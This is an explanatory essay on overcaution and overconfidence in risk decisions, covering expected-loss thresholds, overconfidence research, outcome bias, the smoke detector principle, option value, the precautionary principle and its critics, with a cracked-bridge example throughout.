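# Overcaution and overconfidence as causes of harm in decisions about risk

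## Overcaution and overconfidence defined

People often have to respond to a possible danger before they know whether it is real. Overcaution is guarding against it too heavily, and overconfidence is trusting one's own judgement further than the evidence allows. Both have done harm in public health and technology, and each side in the dispute over advanced AI now accuses the other of one or both. It matters in practice which does more harm, because a rule that reduces missed dangers usually increases needless precautions.

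It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a town's only bridge on a Friday and cannot have it tested until Monday. If she closes a sound bridge, shopkeepers lose a weekend's trade and ambulances have to take a longer route. If she leaves a weak one open and it falls, the people crossing it die. She bears little of either loss, and the two mistakes would mostly harm different people. Someone deciding whether to take a risky holiday can weigh the risks by his own preferences, but the engineer is deciding for other people, so she has to consider their losses as well as her own.

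### False alarms and missed hazards

The crack is either dangerous or harmless, and the engineer either closes the bridge or does not, which gives four possible results.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| People take the precaution | Harm averted | False alarm |
| People take no precaution | Missed hazard | Nothing lost |

A false alarm, or false positive, is action against a danger that turns out not to be real, and a missed hazard, or false negative, is a failure to act against one that turns out to be real. The University of Basel's *Surviving in an Ambiguous World* has a similar table for an ape that cannot tell whether it is looking at a stick or a venomous snake. The rows of that table are what the ape believes, but the rows here are what people do, because an ape can sensibly back away from a fair chance of a snake without believing there is one.

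Real choices seldom have only two options. The engineer could keep lorries off the bridge and let cars across. The National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, note that with cancer-causing substances the problem is often how potent a substance is and what exposure limit to set. Errors do far less harm when both the hazard and the control can vary by degree. A partial cut is also easier to justify than a ban, because each unit of reduced exposure is usually assumed to bring the same gain in health, while people give up the most valuable uses last.

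### Faults in action and faults in belief

The table sorts cases by how they turned out. The engineer does not know on Friday how her case will turn out, so a fair judgement of her choice needs other terms. Overcaution means taking a precaution that is expected to cause more loss than it prevents. Undercaution means omitting a precaution that is expected to prevent more loss than it causes. Both are judged on the evidence available at the time. The expected loss is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, then summed.

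Suppose closing the bridge would cost the town £1 million and a collapse would do £100 million of harm, including deaths. If the chance of collapse is one in a thousand, closing the bridge averts an expected loss of £100,000, so closing it is overcautious. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected loss is £5 million, so leaving it open is undercautious. The threshold is one in a hundred, and closing the bridge is worth the cost if the chance of collapse is higher than that.

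Overconfidence is being surer of a belief than the evidence warrants. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) follows the psychological literature in calling a person overconfident when his degree of belief is closer to 0 or 1 than would be rational on his evidence. By this definition, he can be overconfident that a bridge is safe or that it is about to fall. The opposite of overcaution is undercaution, though overconfidence is mistaken for it, perhaps because people tend to use the word only for the reckless. Overcaution and undercaution are faults in what someone does, whereas overconfidence is a fault in what someone believes, and a single decision can show both kinds of fault or only one.

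Every combination can occur with the bridge. Suppose the evidence supports a one in a thousand chance of collapse. An engineer who is certain that the bridge will fall closes it, so his overconfidence makes him overcautious. A colleague judges the odds correctly but closes it anyway because she would be blamed for a collapse and not for a detour. She is overcautious without being overconfident. Now suppose the evidence supports a one in twenty chance. One engineer leaves the bridge open because it has stood for eighty years and he is sure it will keep standing, so his overconfidence makes him undercautious. Another accepts the one in twenty figure but leaves the bridge open because the mayor wants the traffic for a festival. He is undercautious without being overconfident. Overconfidence can also do no damage, as when an engineer feels certain of collapse on the same evidence and closes the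 bridge, which is the right decision made for a bad reason.

People can also be too unsure. *Risky Business* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020) describes a friend of the writer in San Francisco who left his small apartment only for two short walks in the month after the city's COVID-19 order to shelter in place. The writer thought that a year or more of this would probably be an overreaction. The column treats such cases as underconfidence, which it describes as failing to take chances that would have turned out well. That may be the right word, depending on what the friend believed. He was underconfident if he had good evidence that a walk was safe but could not decide whether it was dangerous, and overconfident if he was sure that it was dangerous. His behaviour would look the same either way, so overcaution alone is poor evidence of a person's state of mind.

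### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean several different things, which Moore and Healy sorted into three kinds in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, control or chance of success, as when a student believes she got five answers out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when she believes she came top but half the class did better. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain number, such as the length of the Nile. In the earlier studies that Moore and Healy cite, the ranges contained the answer less than half the time, instead of the nine times in ten expected from well-judged ranges.

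Moore and Healy measured all three kinds of overconfidence at once. They had 82 students take eighteen ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and assign a probability to every possible score for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. After the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average, but placed themselves 1.36 points too low relative to the other person. After the easy ones, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points and placed themselves 0.48 points too high.

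The proposed explanation is ordinary ignorance. Someone who expected to score 5 on an easy quiz and in fact scored 9 has only a rough feeling of having done well, so she guesses a score between the two, perhaps 8. She knows even less about how other people did, so her guess for them stays nearer to 5. She therefore underestimates her own score but overestimates how far ahead of others she is. On a hard quiz, she would overestimate her own score and think she was further behind others than she was.

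Moore and Healy cite research in which women greatly overestimated their own chance of breast cancer but still thought they were at less risk than other women. Whether they were too worried or too complacent depends on whether their estimates are compared with their actual risk or with their beliefs about other women's risk. Neither overestimation nor overplacement consistently shows which way people err.

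Overprecision was more consistent, with confidence exceeding accuracy on both easy and hard quizzes. The students were 90.5% confident in their ranges, which contained the actual score 73.1% of the time. The ranges were least accurate before a quiz, when the students knew least about it and 55.1% of the ranges contained the score, compared with 85.6% after the students had taken the quiz but before they saw the answers.

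This kind of overconfidence matters most in decisions about risk, because precautions guard against the best guess being wrong, and a person who considers too narrow a range of possibilities leaves that case out. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, tested whether people allow enough room for error when a mistake in one direction does more harm than a mistake in the other. Participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly selected days and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. In some rounds a guess that was too high still earned tickets, and in others a guess that was too low did. It therefore made sense to shade guesses towards the harmless side, and to shade them further the less one knew. Participants did shade their guesses, but by less than their actual knowledge called for. The Association for Psychological Science's *People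 Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that the researchers could counteract this tendency only by giving participants feedback that inflated their errors two and a half times.

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, attributes excessive certainty to neglecting the ways one could be wrong. This applies to alarm as much as to complacency, since an engineer who is certain a bridge will collapse has neglected the ways a crack could be harmless. The experiments concern quiz scores and temperatures rather than bridges and epidemics, so they are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how large it is in public decisions.

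Dorst argues that a gap between confidence and accuracy does not by itself prove overconfidence. He describes a test in which 200 people judged which of two American cities was larger. Their confidence averaged 75%, but they were right 45% of the time. Rational people can also score badly. Someone who knows that a coin is weighted to land heads 60% of the time should be 60% confident of heads on each toss, and if only thirty of a hundred tosses land heads, she has been unlucky. Someone whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook is misinformed, but not necessarily irrational. Dorst would first work out how large the gap between confidence and accuracy should be for rational people on a given test, then compare real people with them.

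### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A decision can also turn out wrong without anyone being at fault. A family that insures its house for forty years and never has a fire gets nothing back for its premiums, but buying the insurance was not a mistake, because nobody could know in advance that the house would be spared. Engineers who close twenty bridges, each with one chance in twenty of collapse, should expect about nineteen false alarms. The closures cost £20 million and avert an expected £100 million of harm, so none of those false alarms was overcautious. If the engineers leave open a bridge with one chance in a thousand of collapse and it falls, they have missed a hazard without being undercautious.

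People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked twenty undergraduates to grade a set of medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician went ahead with a heart operation on a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average grade of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician's information and the odds were identical in both versions. A later replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), also found that outcomes affected the grading.

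Baron and Hershey still see two proper uses of outcomes as evidence. When a judge does not know what the decider knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect a bad decision, which is why governments hold inquiries into accidents and seldom into successes. People can also use outcomes to correct their estimates of the odds in similar decisions later. If engineers give cracked bridges a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse and those bridges keep falling down, the engineers are underestimating the danger of the cracks.

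Hindsight bias makes the sorting even harder. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think that outcome was more likely than it had seemed beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 experiments, Fischhoff reports that people were largely unaware of this effect on their own judgement. Replication results have been mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success, in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025.

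### Which error does more harm?

This is three questions: which error is more common, which does more harm each time, and which is more likely in the case at hand.

The more frequent error can be the less harmful one. An ape that runs from every stick in case it is a snake may be wrong nearly every time and lose little more than a chance of food, while mistaking a single snake for a stick may kill it. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue that when the harms are this unequal, a bias towards the less harmful mistake can improve decisions by making the more harmful one less likely. So a finding that false alarms far outnumber missed hazards would not show that people are too cautious. Small losses do add up, however. Closing a thousand bridges, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse, costs £1 billion and averts an expected £100 million of harm.

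Many people who assess environmental risks consider a false assurance of safety far worse than a false alarm. In a 1978 analysis discussed by the National Academies, Talbot Page wanted regulators to weigh the harm to society from wrongly thinking a substance safe against the harm from wrongly thinking it hazardous. He rejected rules that aim to avoid only one of these errors.

The engineer deciding on Friday whether to close the cracked bridge needs to know the chance that it will fall, and even a complete tally of past errors and their consequences would not give her that. If her department has closed nine sound bridges in a row, she has reason to check how it interprets cracks, but that record is relevant to the tenth bridge only to the extent that the tenth resembles the other nine.

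## How likely a danger must be before precaution pays

The threshold of one in a hundred for the cracked bridge was based on the assumption that closing the bridge would prevent the whole loss. Most precautions prevent only part of a loss. Drivers move barriers, vaccines fail in some recipients, and inspectors overlook faults. A usable threshold has to account for how much of the loss the precaution would prevent.

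### The threshold

Let C be the cost of a precaution and L the loss if the danger is real and nobody guards against it. Let e be the share of that loss which the precaution prevents, and p the probability that the danger is real. People pay C either way, and in return they avoid an expected loss of p × e × L. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when

p > C/(eL).

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents half of a 100-unit loss. It is worth taking if the probability of the danger is above 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. At a probability of 3%, a hundred such precautions cost 100 units, and about three of them save 50 units each, for a total of 150. Taking them is right even though about 97 turn out to be unnecessary. At 1%, they would still cost 100 units but save only about 50.

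When several precautions are available, comparing each one only with doing nothing can be misleading. Suppose banning lorries would cost £200,000 and prevent 60% of the £100 million loss. The ban pays once the chance of collapse exceeds about one in 300. Closing the bridge to cars as well would cost another £800,000 and prevent the remaining £40 million of loss, so it pays only if the chance exceeds one in 50. Between those two figures, the engineer should ban lorries and let cars cross, even where closing the bridge would be better than doing nothing.

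The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2005), in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, applies the same reasoning to the body. Coughing four times an hour takes twice as much energy as coughing twice an hour, but is unlikely to do twice as much against an infection. The best amount of coughing is the point beyond which extra coughing does more harm than good. Too much of a defence and too little may not be equally bad. A slightly excessive defence often does little harm, but a high enough fever can cause seizures, so when the best temperature is uncertain, it is safer for the fever to be too mild than too high.

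The reasoning so far is based only on the expected size of a loss. It doesn't settle how to treat ruin, from which nobody recovers, or small risks that people take repeatedly.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

In Nesse's example, an impala hears a noise behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 300,000. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. If it ran from a thousand noises that each had exactly that chance of being a predator, 999 would be false alarms on average.

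Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, a name he and George Williams introduced in 1994. People put up with many false alarms from a smoke detector because they do little harm compared with an undetected fire. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, on his website, Nesse recalls that he could not believe his own calculations at first.

The figure of 999 applies only to noises at the threshold. The impala also runs from much louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so false alarms are a smaller share of all its flights. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, blurs this difference when he takes a threshold of 1% to mean that 99% of responses will be false alarms. In his earlier paper, he calculated the false alarms among all responses, assuming that dangerous and harmless cues overlap in strength, with averages two standard deviations apart.

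| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Share of cues that come from a real danger | Share of responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 50% | 37% |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 89% |

A well-set alarm is thus wrong most of the time only if missing a danger does serious harm and real danger is uncommon among the things that set the alarm off. Better detection reduces the share of false alarms. When Nesse doubled the distance between the two averages in the last case, that share fell from 89% to 65%, and the system still missed fewer than one danger in a thousand.

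Frequent false alarms do not prove overcaution, but the smoke detector principle does not justify every precaution. Nesse's own counterexample is the ban on parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000, and he suspects that the lost parking is worth far more than the easier access. He suggests that towns might be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department. He had not calculated this, and the result could differ where fires are common or parking is plentiful.

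Whether people take too many precautions depends on how the share that coincide with a real danger compares with the threshold. If the threshold is 2% and only one precaution in 200 (0.5%) coincides with a real danger, people are taking too many. If one in 30 (about 3.3%) does, the precautions are worthwhile on average, though some may still guard against dangers too unlikely to justify them.

False alarms can also make later alarms less useful, because people stop heeding them. Nesse describes habituation, in which an animal reacts less and less to a cue that no harm has followed. His examples are sea slugs and dogs, which are weak evidence of how people will respond to repeated flood warnings. In the earlier example, the precaution against a 3% danger cost 1 unit and saved an expected 1.5. Suppose each false alarm leads people to ignore later warnings that would have saved 0.6 units. Since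 97% of the alarms are false, the expected cost rises to about 1.58 units, which exceeds the expected saving, so the precaution is no longer worthwhile.

A false alarm can lead to more false alarms. Nesse writes that people who have had a panic attack often respond as if they had met a real danger, and become both more cautious and more prone to further attacks.

### What waiting is worth

The engineer can have the crack tested on Monday, so she need not decide the bridge's future on Friday's evidence. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why the chance to learn more matters when a decision cannot be undone. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Environmental economists usually call it quasi-option value.

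*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that may hold valuable genetic information but could be cleared for farming. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if the information proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. If both outcomes are equally likely, committing today to keep the forest permanently has an expected value of 190. Keeping it for now and deciding once the facts are known has an expected value of 230, because the owner can still clear it if the information isn't valuable, a choice that clearing it today would remove.

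Analysts miss this value when they replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then decide as if they would never learn more. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and showed that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even among people who do not mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, including himself, have used the shortcut.

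The same problem arises in launching a new product and in models of when to launch advanced AI. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being harmful, launching it gains 10 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and waiting a year loses 1 unit.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
| Wait, learn for certain whether it is safe, launch only if it is | 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 |
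| Wait, learn nothing, launch anyway | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, but halve the chance of harm before launching | 0.975 × 10 − 0.025 × 100 − 1 = 6.25 |

Learning whether the product is harmful is worth 5 units, because it avoids a loss of 100 in one case out of twenty. A test that detected only a fifth of harmful products and never condemned a safe one would gain 1 unit, just enough to offset the year's delay. If nobody tests or improves the product during that year, the delay loses 1 unit. Fisher similarly argues that postponing an investment project has value only because the investor learns something by waiting.

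The gain from waiting also depends on how hard the launch is to reverse. If the company could recall the product at the first sign of harm and limit the loss to 10, launching at once would be worth 9, which is more than waiting a year to learn whether the product is harmful.

Sometimes people can learn about a danger only by taking the risk. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept that this strengthens the case for some development. In their example, a company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. They think this is unusual in environmental decisions, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal uses without anyone clearing its habitat. The amount of development needed to get the information also matters. Suppose only use can show whether the new product is harmful, and a year's use by a tenth of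 the customers is enough. Launching to that tenth first, and to the rest a year later if it proves harmless, is worth 8.1 units, compared with 4.5 for launching to everyone at once and 3.5 for waiting without a trial.

Irreversible steps can still be justified. In their original paper, quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, which people should then weigh against the costs as usual. The reduction can be small. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

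### Precautions that are hard to undo

Some precautions are hard to reverse. A town can reopen a closed bridge on Monday, but a factory that stands idle will lose its skilled workers to other jobs. Suppose the product in the table is already on sale, and stopping production for a year would reveal whether it is safe but make restarting cost 6 units. Stopping is then worth 0.95 × (10 − 6) − 1, or 2.8, compared with 4.5 for carrying on. Stopping production is therefore not justified, even though the same information at the same yearly cost would have justified delaying the launch.

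Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and keep options open while new information comes in. But freezing the status quo does not always keep options open, because skills and equipment can decay in the meantime.

Climate change involves losses of both kinds. The OECD weighs the irreversible warming that delay may allow against the money governments cannot recover after spending it on control. Option value can even count against protecting the environment. The OECD cites a survey of 158 people about cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa, in which respondents could commit to an improvement now or take another year to learn what it was worth to them. Their answers implied that they wanted compensation for committing now equal to more than 75% of their average willingness to pay.

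The prospect of better science gives a society reasons both to act early and to wait. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compared two societies that use the same possibly toxic substance and hold the same beliefs about it today, but only one expects research to reveal how toxic it is. Some of what people use now stays in the environment and adds to later damage. The society that expects to learn has a reason to use more now, because it will manage the substance better later and can worry less about the future. It also has a reason to use less, because its future will depend on what the research finds, and people tend to keep something in reserve when the future is uncertain.

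The balance depends on people's attitudes to risk. Economists measure risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average, as A = −v″/v′, where v is the value people place on consumption. They measure prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, as P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of learning justifies consuming less now only if P is greater than 2A. The standard assumption is that people's aversion to gambling a given percentage of their wealth is the same however wealthy they are. Under that assumption, P is greater than 2A only if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of this coefficient range from 0.1 to 100.

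Gollier and colleagues also simulated the choice. With a coefficient of 0.5, better prospects of learning cut early use of the substance from 10 units to 4, and to below 2 when people could not remove what they had released. With a coefficient of 2, better prospects of learning increased early use, unless the inability to remove the substance offset this effect. Their model covers only one kind of irreversibility, and they note that Kolstad reached results less favourable to early precaution by assuming that people could not quickly scale back their investment in pollution control. The general case for acting early because science will improve is therefore weaker than it sounds, and depends heavily on which losses are harder to reverse.

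### How much evidence is enough

The threshold also determines how strong the evidence has to be before people act on it. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

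With a threshold of 1%, the engineer should leave the bridge open only if she is at least 99% confident that it is safe. If selling defective buckles costs four times as much as checking the batch again, the threshold is 25%, and the factory needs only 75% confidence to sell. So the engineer can close the bridge without proof that it is dangerous, and the factory can sell the buckles without proof that they are sound. Drug regulators make a similar choice when they decide what errors to allow in a trial.

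Rudner drew a larger conclusion, that scientists must make value judgements in their work, because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely and someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. An engineer's report that a bridge has a 2% chance of collapse could serve both a town with a threshold of 1% and a farmer with a threshold of 5% for a similar bridge on his own land.

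Jeffrey's division of labour prevents people from counting the same harm twice. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.5% chance that the bridge will collapse, but the engineer reports 2% because a collapse would be terrible. The town already took that severity into account when it set its threshold for closure at 1%. It therefore closes the bridge and is unintentionally overcautious by its own standard.

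The division is hard to maintain fully. The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, also applies it to earlier steps in research, such as classifying an ambiguous tissue sample. An inspector who has to record a faint line on an X-ray as a crack or a scratch faces the same difficulty before anyone calculates a probability. According to *Inductive Risk*, Douglas goes further and makes social values part of the ideal for scientific reasoning as well as a fact about how scientists work. One can accept her point about classification without going that far. The inspector could record the line as doubtful, so that whoever estimates the chance of collapse knows about the doubt.

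### When people dispute the probability

Experts often disagree about the probability of a danger by a factor of ten or more. This matters less when all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold for taking a precaution. If the threshold is 2%, an expert who puts the danger at 3% and another who puts it at 30% should both want the precaution.

Disagreement is harder to handle when the experts' estimates fall on either side of the threshold. Suppose one expert says 0.5% and another says 5%. Weighted equally, their estimates average 2.75%, which is high enough to justify the precaution, as is any average that gives the higher estimate more than a third of the weight. Only the weighted average matters for a single choice between acting and not acting, but the spread matters when deciding whether to investigate further. With equal weights, taking the precaution at once is worth an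 expected 0.375 units. Finding out first which expert is right would double that if the danger did not occur in the meantime, so an investigation would be worth up to 0.375 units. It would be worth nothing if both experts said 2.75%, because there would be no disagreement to settle.

An overconfident expert on either side may dismiss an investigation worth doing. Because overprecision is common, decision-makers have some reason to assume more uncertainty about p than either expert admits.

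Nobody can credibly estimate how likely some dangers are. The OECD counts catastrophic climate change among them and notes that waiting may still be useful if it reveals something about the odds. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, list it among the effects that may support early precaution. It supports precaution most clearly when the danger is poorly understood and the precaution is familiar, but it can count against a precaution whose own effects are just as uncertain. Gollier and Treich also warn that interested parties can exploit missing evidence, and that governments can use precaution as a cover for protectionism.

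## The precautionary principle and its critics

When nobody can say how likely a danger is, people often appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules about acting against harm before the science is settled. An early form guided West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) traces the principle's first international recognition to a 1982 United Nations charter and reports that at least fourteen international documents contain some version of it. These versions differ so much that a good argument against one may not apply to another.

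### Weak and strong forms

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out waiting for certainty, which in effect sets the threshold for acting at a 100% probability of harm, but it leaves open what the threshold should be.

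A stronger form came out of a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The text calls for precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

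The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has the same three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity might do a certain kind of damage, and the evidence for this reaches a certain standard, people should apply the remedy.

| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment |
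| Knowledge condition | Evidence may fall short of full certainty | Some causes and effects may be unproven |
| Remedy | Do not postpone cost-effective measures for lack of certainty | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* takes the burden of proof to mean that a company must show its product is safe to some agreed standard. It calls it a common misconception that the company must prove beyond all doubt that the product is harmless, a requirement that would prevent it from ever selling anything. Having to show safety gives a company a reason to test its product, whereas a company that can sell until somebody else proves harm may prefer not to find out whether the product is harmful.

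### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's best-known criticism, which he developed further in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance at all. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The principle forbids any option that may cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Nearly every option may cause serious harm, including regulation and doing nothing.
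3. The principle therefore forbids nearly every option.

A rule against every option that might lead to a death would forbid all three choices open to the engineer with the cracked bridge. If she leaves the bridge open, it may fall. If she closes it, an ambulance may arrive too late to save a patient. If she bans only lorries, one of them may kill a child on the detour through a village.

Much of the argument depends on the second premise, which has good support. Sunstein points out that large safety margins can lead people to switch to more dangerous products, and that large expenditures are associated with worse health. Economists call such cases risk-risk trade-offs because reducing one danger increases another.

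Critics reply that Sunstein attacks a position few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall thinks Sunstein's objection assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. The objection doesn't depend on the second assumption, because a rule that forbids every option with a possible serious harm forbids both the larger and the smaller risk, however much they differ.

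Randall's argument about the trigger is stronger, since most versions of the principle apply only to serious dangers. Even so, some people have endorsed something close to the version Sunstein criticizes. Sunstein quotes the president of Friends of the Earth, who told a Senate hearing in 2002 that when an activity might cause significant damage and the science is uncertain, society should prevent the activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

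A defender could make such a ban consistent by applying it only to new activities. Suppose a disease kills ten in every thousand patients, and a new drug would prevent all of those deaths but kill one patient in every thousand. The narrower ban would forbid using the drug but not withholding it, so it would no longer contradict itself. But it would give clear advice only because it doesn't count the harm of refusing the drug, and nine more patients in every thousand would die.

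The objection therefore succeeds against rules that prohibit anything that might do serious harm, as long as people also apply those rules to precautions. It does not affect Rio, which prohibits nothing. Wingspread is harder to classify because it also calls for examining the full range of alternatives, including no action. Anyone who does this will notice the patients who would die without the drug, but the statement gives no method for weighing their deaths against the deaths the drug would cause.

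Sunstein accepts the weak forms as a useful truism, citing a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that society should take no costly steps against global warming until it is sure there is a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the weak forms more credit. He reads them as a rule about how to decide, which excludes any method that leads to inaction whenever evidence is incomplete. The rule would exclude cost-benefit analysis if analysts refused to recommend anything without exact probabilities.

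### Making the principle consistent

Steel also proposes a way to act on the principle without contradiction. A version of the principle must meet a requirement he calls proportionality, which combines consistency and efficiency. It must not recommend against its own precautions, and people must choose the least costly of the precautions it can consistently recommend. To find a suitable version, people choose a safety target and then the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the version consistent.

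Suppose a government bans any pesticide that might cause cancer. Farmers would switch to another spray, which might also cause cancer, so the rule would be a reason to reject the ban as well as the first pesticide. The government could instead require evidence from animal experiments. If only the first pesticide has caused tumours in animals, the government can ban it, and the rule gives no reason to reject the ban. If washing the crop would meet the same safety target more cheaply, the government should require washing instead of a ban.

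This answers the charge of paralysis, but a consistent rule can still be a bad one. The second spray may have passed only because nobody has tested it. The safety target may also be too strict. Suppose a town allows no bridge more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of collapse, and closing the cracked bridge is the only way to meet this target. The town would then close it at a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse. That decision is consistent and efficient in Steel's sense but, on the earlier figures, overcautious. To avoid this, the town must compare the downsides of meeting its target with the harm the target prevents.

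People must also be able to apply the standard of evidence. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) discusses a rule that requires low-cost protection for an AI system once the probability that it is sentient (able to have good or bad experiences) passes some threshold. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness, how much weight each sign deserves and whether the signs apply to AI at all. The margin of error may therefore span the threshold, so that nobody can say with confidence which side a system is on.

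Someone who had to choose could still average the estimates, as with the experts who disagreed about a danger by a factor of ten. But the average depends on how much weight each estimate gets, and here the weights are also disputed. Investigating first would not help much either if McClelland is right that consciousness is deeply resistant to scientific study.

### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

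Of the decision rules that need no probabilities, maximin is the one most often linked to precaution. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applying it to every decision leads to poor choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, with another worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is better than 5. But if the favourable circumstances have a 99% chance, the expected values are 6.99 for the first option and 14.9 for the second.

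The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to use maximin only under conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must know little or nothing about how likely the outcomes are. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. The threats they consider must also be realistic.

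Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. It fits the middle conditions well, since a family that can afford the premium would rather pay it than risk losing its house. It fits the first condition less well, because insurers know fairly accurately how often houses burn down. With good figures, the family can justify the policy without maximin, by comparing the premium with what the loss would do to its life.

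The conditions prevent the contradiction Sunstein describes, because maximin applies only if some option has an acceptable worst outcome. They also leave many hard cases undecided. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary or do nothing, but it would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5.

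| | Treatment would save the lake | Lake would recover anyway | Lake would die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, since its worst outcome is a loss of 12, compared with 17 for adding iron acetate. Minimax regret instead compares each outcome with the best one possible in the same circumstances, and selects the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. This rule favours adding iron acetate, which falls short by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7. Hansson considers maximin the properly precautionary rule, while the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret. Gardiner's conditions do not settle the matter if a dead lake is unacceptable, because the lake may die under either option.

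Two of the conditions are also in some tension. People must know almost nothing about the probabilities, but enough to dismiss unrealistic threats. They can judge that a threat is likely enough to take seriously without being able to say how likely it is, but two people can reach different judgements, and Gardiner thinks the dispute over climate change is about whether his conditions hold.

Sunstein accepts a similar, narrow principle. In *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin particularly important for extremely bad outcomes whose probabilities science cannot estimate. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three grounds for precaution against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and known odds differ from unknown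 ones.

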